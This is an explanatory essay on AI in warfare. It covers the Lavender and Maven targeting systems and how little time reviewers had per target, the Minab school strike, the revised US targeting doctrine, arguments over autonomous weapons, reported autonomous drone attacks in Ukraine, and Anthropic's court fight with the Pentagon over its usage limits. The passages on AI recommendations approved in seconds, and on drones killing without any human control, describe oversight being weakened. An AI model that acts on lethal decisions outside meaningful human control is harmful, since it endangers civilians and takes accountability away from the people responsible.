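In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel's army had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that the program marked up to 37,000 people and that an internal check had found about one name in ten to be wrong. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

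At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If one name in ten was wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", reportedly used mobile phone data to alert operators when a listed person reached a given place. Abraham's sources said this was often the person's home, where the family would be too. Checking the target's sex does not help determine whether an attack there would be proportionate.

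According to The Cove, the army acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The army called the figures "baseless in fact", denied that the system was autonomous, and pointed to its rule that analysts must verify targets independently.

In both accounts, a person approved each target, so the dispute is about how much work that person did. Records of what analysts consulted for each name, and for how long, could settle it, but Israel has not published such records.

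Peter Layton wrote for RUSI in 2025 that software favours things it can count and targets that are easy to find, and that the people who work with it begin to favour them too, an effect The Cove also recounts. An officer could then follow every step of the procedure and still overlook whatever the program doesn't measure.

### A target every 86 seconds

Project Maven, the programme behind the 2018 protest at Google, has grown into the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. By March 2026 every US combatant command used it, and the Pentagon planned to give it stable long-term funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system takes in more than 179 data feeds. She said language models, including Anthropic's Claude,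 had raised the number of targets it could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within a week. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, called this nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* suggests that AI made this rate possible. Summers writes that Maven helped to generate and prioritise the targets, but there is no public count of how many of the 1,000 it suggested or how many of its suggestions people rejected.

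A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That would be the review time if a single person checked them all, one after another, without sleeping. A headquarters has more people than that, so the average time is:

time per target = reviewers × hours each works ÷ number of targets

If software recommends 1,000 targets a day, twenty reviewers working 12 hours each can spend about 14 minutes on each target. If every target needs both an analyst and a lawyer, they have to share those 14 minutes. A hundred reviewers would have 72 minutes per target. At 5,000 targets a day, twenty reviewers would have less than three minutes per target, and a commander who had to sign off on every target personally would have 17 seconds for each, even working 24 hours a day.

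Analysts can spend more time on each new target if they prepared others before the war. The US military has long had detailed procedures for preparing targets, and *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page manual on the subject. Suppose analysts had built files on 800 of the 1,000 targets before the war, and each needed only a two-minute final check. Those checks would take 27 of the 240 hours, leaving 64 minutes for each of the 200 new targets.

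A rate of one target every 86 seconds therefore doesn't prove that anyone was careless, especially on the first day of a war, when planners have had time to prepare. But a two-minute check will catch a mistake in an old file only if the reviewer looks at something newer than the file. As the war goes on and prepared targets run out, reviewers have less earlier work to rely on.

People who know the process disagree about how much human judgement remains. Manson told GZERO Media that the US military insists commanders always make the final decision, but that the process below them moves so fast that they are becoming less able to cross-check. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) maintains that human judgement remains central to targeting. Witnesses at a hearing on 16 September told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in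 control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

The retired Air Force general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the "kill chain" and AI controlling it. The distinction is useful, but a headquarters can drift from support to control without changing its software, by giving officers less time to review each recommendation. An officer who has an hour for each file can treat the recommendation as one piece of evidence, but can do little except agree or refuse if the time is cut to 17 seconds.

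### The school in Minab

On that first day, US forces bombed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, and Bloomberg reported that at least 123 of the dead were children.

Most of what the public knows about the causes of the strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026, which cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan's (2026) summary of the investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, overreliance on AI, and staff cuts that had hit the office responsible for protecting civilians. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

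Erfan's headline goes further than these findings, because the officials named AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon has not published a conclusion.

The causes could easily have reinforced one another. If a database wrongly lists a building as military, software can match the building to that entry and recommend it as a target with high confidence. A reviewer who checks the recommendation against the same database will find no discrepancy. Someone who looked for a recent photograph might see a playground, but staff cuts make it less likely that anyone has time to look.

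The strike might have happened even without AI. In May 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officers misidentified the building, and the databases they checked still listed the embassy at its old address. Outdated records were a problem before AI, but software lets a force act on many more of them in a day.

The two companies have said little that would settle the question. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be true even if Maven recommended the school, since a program that passes on an old record is working as designed. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The retired general David Petraeus said in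 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but the information that person had seen matters more.

The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved. CNN later found that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. As of 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, Newsweek reported. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a question the unpublished review might help to settle.

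### The revised targeting doctrine

On 25 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had rewritten its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how the armed services choose and attack targets together. The Pentagon had approved the new version in April without publishing it. Under the existing procedures a person initiates each action, but under the new version AI would start some steps with human supervision, according to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*.

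In *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, Wondrasek (2026) quotes the key phrase as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". He takes it to mean that AI will initiate strikes while people watch and can veto them. The phrase alone doesn't establish that, because "actions" could include sending a drone to photograph a site or adding a building to a list. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement.

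Even on the narrower reading, the change would be important. If software determines which sites to investigate and when to propose an attack, the officer who approves the attack may be the first person to have thought about the target.

Wondrasek reports that the doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, but gives no ethical guidelines for resolving them. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years and drew on lessons from past operations, so it was not simply a response to the war on Iran. Outsiders cannot check how the passages fit together, because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

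### Proposed remedies

Human Rights Watch wants states to explain in their doctrine how they will maintain the standard of civilian protection when they use AI. It fears that the standard will fall if officers rely on a program's probabilities instead of making the judgements the law requires. Summers wants allied governments to agree now which judgements must be left to humans.

A rule could set a **time floor** by forbidding anyone to approve an AI-recommended target in less than, say, ten minutes. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each could still approve 1,440 targets a day, more than US forces hit on the first day in Iran. Approving 5,000 a day would take about 70 reviewers. The Tornado case suggests that even a short wait can help when new information is on its way, but defences against incoming missiles would need an exemption. A floor also can't make reviewers pay attention, since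 they can just wait for the ten minutes to pass. There seems to be no published test of how long a floor for targeting should be.

**Independent confirmation.** Wondrasek describes Eli Talbert's proposals to separate the analyst who finds a target from the commander who approves it, and to hide the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. The analyst would also have to write a one-sentence reason. The Cove proposes that a second officer approve strikes above a set level of risk to civilians.

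Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment recorded a judgement first and still changed 23% of their answers. The researchers did not test the opposite order, so the result doesn't show whether answering first helps.

A second check is most useful when it relies on different evidence, as the earlier calculation on false identifications showed. After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). The expanded use of AI could help if the new programs use recent images or other new sources, but they will confirm the same mistakes if they use the same outdated databases.

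**Logging.** The Cove suggests that units record which model recommended each strike, its confidence score, what people did to verify the target, and any doubts about the training data. Senior staff would then review the records together. The records would be more useful if they also included the time spent on each file and the number of rejections. If an officer approved 400 targets in a row at 20 seconds each, the list might have been excellent, but a supervisor should check. Logging can't save the people hit by the first mistaken strike, and it does little for public accountability if the armed forces keep the results secret, as the Pentagon has done with its review of Minab.

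The Cove also recommends that officers study AI-assisted targeting when they join and again at staff college. It proposes five questions for a legal officer to put to the commander during operations, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI and what the commander would ask if given ten more seconds.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a middling background in AI relied on it most, which is a reason to be careful about short courses. A one-day introduction might make officers trust AI more. But they compared people who already had different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so the effect of a course is uncertain. An army could measure it during exercises by hiding known errors in the target lists and counting how many the trained and untrained officers catch.

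## Whether a machine may make the decision to kill

When software recommends targets, a person still approves each attack, even if the review is brief. An autonomous weapon that targets people attacks without that approval. Critics object that the law of war requires judgement machines lack, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the killing, and that it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose who dies. These objections rest on different premises, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

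### Does a weapon "decide" anything?

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said of such drones, "Machines are making decisions to strike." Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called the Zaporizhzhia drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Both quotations are from the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

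The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller would prefer Kushnikov's description. Heller argues that people misuse the term "decision making" when they apply it to autonomous weapons, and that the moral objection to machine killing depends on this misuse. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that these weapons deserve scrutiny even if they don't decide as people do, because they transform the role of the people who used to decide.

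Heller is probably right about today's drones. A program that matches camera images to learned patterns doesn't weigh reasons for and against killing anyone. But if no person weighs those reasons during the attack either, the only human judgement is the commander's decision to launch, and the important question is whether that is enough.

### The legal argument

The legal argument runs as follows:

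1. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.
2. Applying these rules takes judgement about what people intend and what an advantage is worth.
3. Machines cannot exercise that judgement.
4. So an autonomous weapon cannot apply the rules.
5. So it is unlawful to attack with one.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, defends premises 2 and 3 from experience as a US Army Ranger platoon leader. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and social cues to work out which. Ramos argues that "AI computes; it does not judge." Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close combat on the ground.

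The weakest step is from 4 to 5. An artillery shell can't apply the rules either, but armies can use shells lawfully because the law binds the people who attack. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks that aren't directed at a specific military objective, as well as weapons that can't be directed at one or whose effects can't be limited as the law requires. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) discusses autonomous weapons under these rules and considers modern ones a further step towards "a less brutal and bloody enterprise". A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks across an empty desert has applied the rules in advance. In a crowded street, that judgement could be out of date within a minute. The legal argument therefore supports strict limits on where and how long such weapons search, but not a ban on all of them.

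The argument is stronger against weapons that pick out individual people. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A gun crew that shells an enemy trench may lawfully kill a wounded man lying in it, because the crew's target is the trench. But if a drone flies into the trench and dives at the wounded man, he is the target. The drone, unlike the shell, therefore needs to be able to recognise that someone is out of the fight.

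### How well do soldiers judge?

Ramos's own case shows how human judgement can fail. In August 2009 Ramos's platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet.

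All the evidence agreed, but it may not have been as independent as it seemed. Soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see any movement as the enemy. Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but still wants a person to make the final decision. The incident is better support for the claim that AI might have helped than for leaving the final decision to a person, since even a simple device that blocked fire towards friendly positions might have done better than an experienced officer.

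Human judgement did contribute something after the shooting. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own, which no weapon could have done.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually break the law of war less often than soldiers do, because a robot doesn't have to fire first to protect itself and doesn't get frightened, tired or vengeful. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He also proposed an "ethical governor", a separate part of the software that would block unlawful attacks.

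Deptula, a retired general, makes a similar case in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He expects well-designed autonomous weapons to make the use of force more ethical when experienced operators who know the law employ them.

Arkin's comparison works best for crimes that soldiers commit against orders, out of anger or fear, and badly for crimes that leaders order. A government planning a massacre now needs many people to carry it out, some of whom may refuse or tell a journalist. With obedient machines, it needs fewer people and can leave out the ethical governor.

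### The responsibility argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an intelligent aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned or misidentified anyone. It attacks them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. In *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), the philosopher asked who should stand trial for the aircraft's attack, and argued roughly as follows:

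1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly take the blame for wrongful deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't, if they warned of the risk or if the machine learned to act in ways they could not predict.
3. The commander can't, because the orders did not determine what the machine did.
4. The machine can't, because nobody can punish it.
5. So nobody can, and using such a machine in war is unethical.

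Sparrow bases premise 1 partly on respect. He argues that an army treats people "like vermin" if it kills them without anyone accepting responsibility, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. To support premise 2, he compares the programmers to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

On premise 4, Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it. He argues that none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. Such a robot would be a moral person, and its death would matter as much as a soldier's. Sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using machines, which is to keep soldiers from dying.

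Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He had in mind machines that would form and revise something like their own beliefs and values, and he thought the weapons of 2007 raised no problems that other long-range weapons did not already raise. A drone trained to recognise trucks and dive at them is much closer to the weapons of 2007 than to the aircraft he imagined.

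*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the same journal, rejects Sparrow's conclusion and argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. One possible argument for this objection is that any machine independent enough to excuse its commander would also be independent enough to take the blame. If its behaviour comes from its design, training and orders, the people behind those are responsible. If it acts on reasons of its own, it seems to be a proper target for blame.

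Sparrow answers that child soldiers are already in this position. They make choices that their commanders don't fully control, but they are too young to be held responsible for those choices. The example is a good one, but it undermines premise 3, because people do blame the adults who send children into battle, and few think this unfair. A commander can likewise deserve blame for sending out a machine that nobody could control.

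Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible. They suggest that a person of high enough standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This answers the worry about unfairness to the officer as long as the officer volunteers, which a lieutenant ordered to sign has not done. Accepting responsibility in advance also would not explain to a dead man's family why the machine selected him.

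The legal doctrine of command responsibility, which covers crimes by a commander's subordinates, doesn't fit this problem well. A drone isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Lawyers who think existing law is enough rely mainly on the simpler idea that whoever launches the weapon is the attacker and is responsible for the attack.

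Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, objects that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while out of contact is unlikely to be prosecuted. That is probably true, but prosecutions over attacks are rare even when people aim every bomb, as at Grdelica. A gap in criminal law also doesn't show that nobody is morally responsible. Legislators could narrow the gap by making it a crime to use such weapons recklessly.

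Castellanos-Jankiewicz also makes a point that is harder to answer, which is that when a drone flies without a link, investigators may never find out what the drone detected. A munition that destroys itself on impact usually destroys the best record of why it attacked. Ramos, by contrast, learned of the mistake from a panicked radio call and could explain what had caused it.

Keeping a person in the loop doesn't fully solve the problem either. Sparrow gave the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an icon that an AI system has labelled hostile. If the label is wrong, the pilot decided to fire but relied on a judgement that no person made. Officers who approve targets from a program's list may be in the same position.

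### The dignity argument

The dignity argument does not depend on mistakes:

1. A human life has a worth that whoever takes it must be able to understand.
2. A machine cannot understand it.
3. So a machine that selects and kills a person wrongs that person, even if the target is lawful and the machine makes no error.

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered the reasons for it, much as a court can't convict someone by an automatic process. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, argued that autonomous weapons reduce people to objects and leave them no chance of appealing to their killer's humanity. Sparrow's later version, in *Robots and Respect*, is that accepted weapons can convey some respect for the enemy, whereas autonomous weapons convey none, or even disrespect.

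A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that this difference between autonomous and accepted weapons is illusory. An artillery crew 20 kilometres away never sees the soldiers it kills and knows nothing about them, and the shell doesn't deliberate. The crew knows that people will probably die, but so does the officer who launches an autonomous drone. If the drone attack violates the victims' dignity because nobody considered them as individuals, the shelling does too.

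Land mines don't deliberate either, but they are a more awkward example for defenders of autonomous weapons because most countries have banned anti-personnel mines. Sparrow counted land mines among the weapons that kill without anyone taking responsibility for who dies. But the main reason for the ban was that mines keep killing and maiming civilians for years after a war.

The one real difference between the drone and the shell is that a drone targeting people autonomously has to sort them. It checks each person it detects for features its developers trained it on, such as a rifle or a uniform. Many people find this more disturbing than a shell. But human soldiers also choose targets by their uniforms, and the law usually lets them attack an enemy soldier whatever that soldier is doing at the time.

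Heyns is also right that machines lack mercy, though soldiers don't reliably show it. The poet Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German soldier taking a bath. Graves disliked shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to a sergeant, who shot the German. Still, some soldiers hold their fire when the law would let them shoot. A machine will do so only if someone has programmed it to, and armies have little reason to ask for that.

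The dignity argument is a good reason to feel uneasy about machines that seek out and kill people, but it is harder to use as a rule. It either forbids too many weapons, including most artillery, or relies on a distinction between weapons that the victims would hardly notice.

### If machines become more accurate than people

*Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that the pace of change is a major problem for any rule based on the technology of the day. For example, a ban justified by drones' errors would lose that justification if, in ten years, a drone mistook civilians for fighters less often than trained soldiers do, even in a crowded street.

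If drones could tell civilians from combatants better than humans can, the legal argument against letting machines decide to kill would lose much of its force on distinction. The law might even require an army that had such drones to use them, because the rule on precautions covers the choice of weapons. Kramer reports that some experts already think future weapons should be required to have AI, because an unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit.

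People would still have to judge proportionality. Perfect recognition would let a drone count the civilians near a bridge, but not determine whether destroying the bridge justifies killing them. Commanders could settle simple cases in advance, for example by forbidding the drone to attack if it detects any civilian within 50 metres. They couldn't do this for an attack whose value depends on how the battle is going.

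Better accuracy per attack also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks a month and hit the wrong target in 5% of them, while drones would hit the wrong target in 2%.

| | Attacks a month | Error rate | Wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Drones, same number of attacks | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Drones, four times as many attacks | 4,000 | 2% | 80 |

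The drones save lives only if the army attacks less than two and a half times as often as before. Cheap weapons that need no pilots make it tempting to attack more often. Errors would also be less evenly spread. If the software mistakes a long-handled farm tool for a rifle, every copy makes that error until someone corrects the software, although one correction can fix every copy.

Greater accuracy would partly weaken the responsibility argument. The more reliably a weapon does what its commander wants, the fairer it is to hold the commander responsible for what it does. But it would be harder to blame anyone for the remaining mistakes, because a commander could reply that the weapon had a better record than any soldier. The number of wrongful deaths might fall while the share with nobody to blame rises.

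The dignity argument would be unaffected in principle, since it doesn't depend on errors. But in the example with 1,000 attacks, acting on it by insisting on human shooters would mean 30 more wrong targets every month. Villagers near the fighting would surely prefer the more accurate drone. It is hard to justify making them bear the extra risk so that a human makes the decision to kill enemy soldiers.

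### The Ukrainian test

In 2024 Ukraine sent ten quadcopter drones to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what their supplier, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, called "Terminator Mode". Kokhanovskyy described the test to New Scientist in 2026 at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones later searched the area and found that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

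The account is detailed but rests mainly on Kokhanovskyy's word. A drone maker has an interest in making drones sound effective, though admitting to a kind of attack that Ukraine forbids would be an unusual way to promote them. It is also hard to check what killed the soldiers, because there is no video from the attack and, on a busy front, another weapon could have killed them before their bodies were found.

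If the account is accurate, this is the clearest reported case of a machine choosing people to kill. The legal problem with "everything" is that the drones would apparently have attacked a medic or a wounded man as readily as a rifleman, even if the commander knew that there were no civilians in the area.

Responsibility, by contrast, is fairly easy to assign. The programmer, the commander and the government that permitted the test, the three candidates raised in Small Wars Journal (2026), probably all share it. Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", and people who know that can't later claim they didn't expect what the machine did.

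### Russia's V2U

The evidence on the V2U, a loitering munition Russia used in 2025, is technical and comes mostly from Ukraine. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Ukrainian analysts found that captured V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but carried computers powerful enough to run recognition software. The drones also appeared to select their own targets and to coordinate in groups by seeing markings painted on one another.

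The missing radio parts show that nobody could have called the drones off, but not that the drones selected targets, because a drone without a radio link can also fly to coordinates that someone entered beforehand. The computers and the observed behaviour make target selection likely, but outsiders can't tell how the software chose between, say, a military truck and a delivery van.

CSIS also found that Russia kept developing and using the drone "despite resulting civilian casualties". The responsibility argument is weak here because commanders who launch a weapon after learning that it hits civilians can no longer call those casualties unforeseeable.

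### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Drones attacked the petrol station on 6 July and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. The deaths are well documented, but the claim that AI guided the drone comes from Ukrainian officials, investigators and drone experts. They say the drone had no antenna and flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. It carried an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer, on which they found images of the terrain and code showing that it had been trained to recognise targets such as propane tanks.

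Reporters saw the remains of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that both contained its Jetson Orin minicomputer. But the New York Times article shows no remains of the drone that caused the deaths, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out. Headlines such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) leave out this uncertainty. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Her statement is consistent with the earlier report on the V2U only if the casualties in that report were injuries, or deaths that nobody had documented in detail.

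Even on the Ukrainian account, the machine didn't choose to kill these people. An operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it would pick the exact point to hit, probably the propane tanks. It crashed into a wall on the way, and the explosion killed people nearby.

The people who chose the petrol station are responsible for the attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues from this case that responsibility breaks down, because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but they also selected that particular station. If it had no military use, as local air defence officials suggest, the attack was unlawful before the drone took off, and anyone could foresee that people might be there. Better software would not have helped, since a drone that reached the propane tanks might have killed more people.

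### Which of these uses would official principles allow?

American and British rules don't bind Ukraine or Russia, but they can show whether American or British forces would be allowed to do the same things.

An American version of the Ukrainian test would need senior review under Directive 3000.09, because the directive's exemptions for autonomous weapons don't cover attacks on people. Calling it a test would not avoid the review, since the directive counts using a prototype in real operations as fielding. The reviewing officials could approve it if the drones kept to a set area and time and had passed realistic tests. Drones that attack everything they see ought to fail, but because they discriminate poorly between targets, not because they lack an operator.

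In the petrol station case, an operator selected the station, and the drone arguably chose only where to hit it. Although newspapers called the drone fully autonomous, it might therefore count as semi-autonomous under the directive and not need senior review. The rule of distinction, rather than the directive, would forbid the attack.

| Use | US policy | British policy | Article 36's version of meaningful human control |
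|---|---|---|---|
| Drones told to attack everyone in an area | Possible after senior review, but should fail as described | Possible if the ministry finds the preset limits adequate | No |
| V2U searching for military vehicles | Possible after senior review, if tests show it can recognise them | Possible on the same condition | No, if it makes several attacks or nobody can intervene |
| Drone sent to a civilian petrol station | No, because the target is unlawful | No, for the same reason | No, because nobody could intervene |

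Britain's principles come closest to the dignity argument, because their human-centricity principle requires respect even for the targets of military action. The Ministry of Defence hasn't said whether using a machine to select people to kill could ever meet that requirement. Russia's position would allow all three kinds of weapon, because it lets each state choose its own form of human control. The law of war would still forbid the attack on the petrol station.

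Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define what appropriate human judgement means throughout an engagement, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a lethal autonomous weapon. For the Ukrainian test, that would mean asking what the commander knew before launch about the people in the area, and how the drones would treat someone trying to surrender.

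Ukraine's rule on human targets is stricter than the American or British one. It forbids drones from making the final choice of a human target by themselves, according to Tom's Hardware, which doesn't say whether the ban was already in force during the 2024 test. Officials at the press event said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban. Ukraine has been testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza had found no reports of deaths from those attacks as of late August.

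## Whether AI suppliers may set limits on lethal use

Ukraine's government bans its own forces from letting drones choose human targets. In 2026 the US Defense Department and one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, went to court after a dispute over whether a company may also set such limits.

### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order appears in his AI strategy under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". A supplier that accepts this language lets the department use its models for anything the law allows. According to the Arms Control Association, the order implied that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

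A use can be lawful and still break the department's own policy, including Directive 3000.09. The law of war sets no maximum failure rate for weapons and doesn't ban autonomous ones as such. If the department wanted a language model to assign targets to fifty drones, without a person approving each target, "any lawful use" would allow it as long as the attack was lawful.

### Anthropic's two limits

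The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes the negotiations in detail. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The department had asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

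Anthropic's main reason for its limits on weapons use was that it believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon in a January email that the company based the limits on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. In a public statement on 26 February, he wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today’s technology can safely and reliably do".

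Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The company also objected that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Better test results could resolve its concern about reliability, but not this objection.

The limit on weapons was fairly narrow. Lin's account mentions no restriction on software that recommends targets, and US forces reportedly used Claude within the Maven targeting system during the war on Iran. Like the directive's senior review, the limit apparently did not apply when officers approve a program's targets in seconds, because a person still orders the attack.

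### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

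Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. He formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the negotiations, was still exchanging draft contract language with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

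### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
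| Risk it covers | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| First decision | 26 March: injunction against the designation and both bans | 8 April: refusal to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2–1 |
| What followed | Further appeals possible | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

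The March injunction restored the situation as it was before 27 February. It neither required the Pentagon to use Claude nor stopped it from switching to other suppliers.

In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a fair chance to respond before acting. She found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

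In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" means deceptive and subversive acts, not restrictions that a company openly states and enforces (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

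The two rulings can both stand because the laws define the risk differently. Together they let the Pentagon remove Claude and keep it out of defence work, but they block the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

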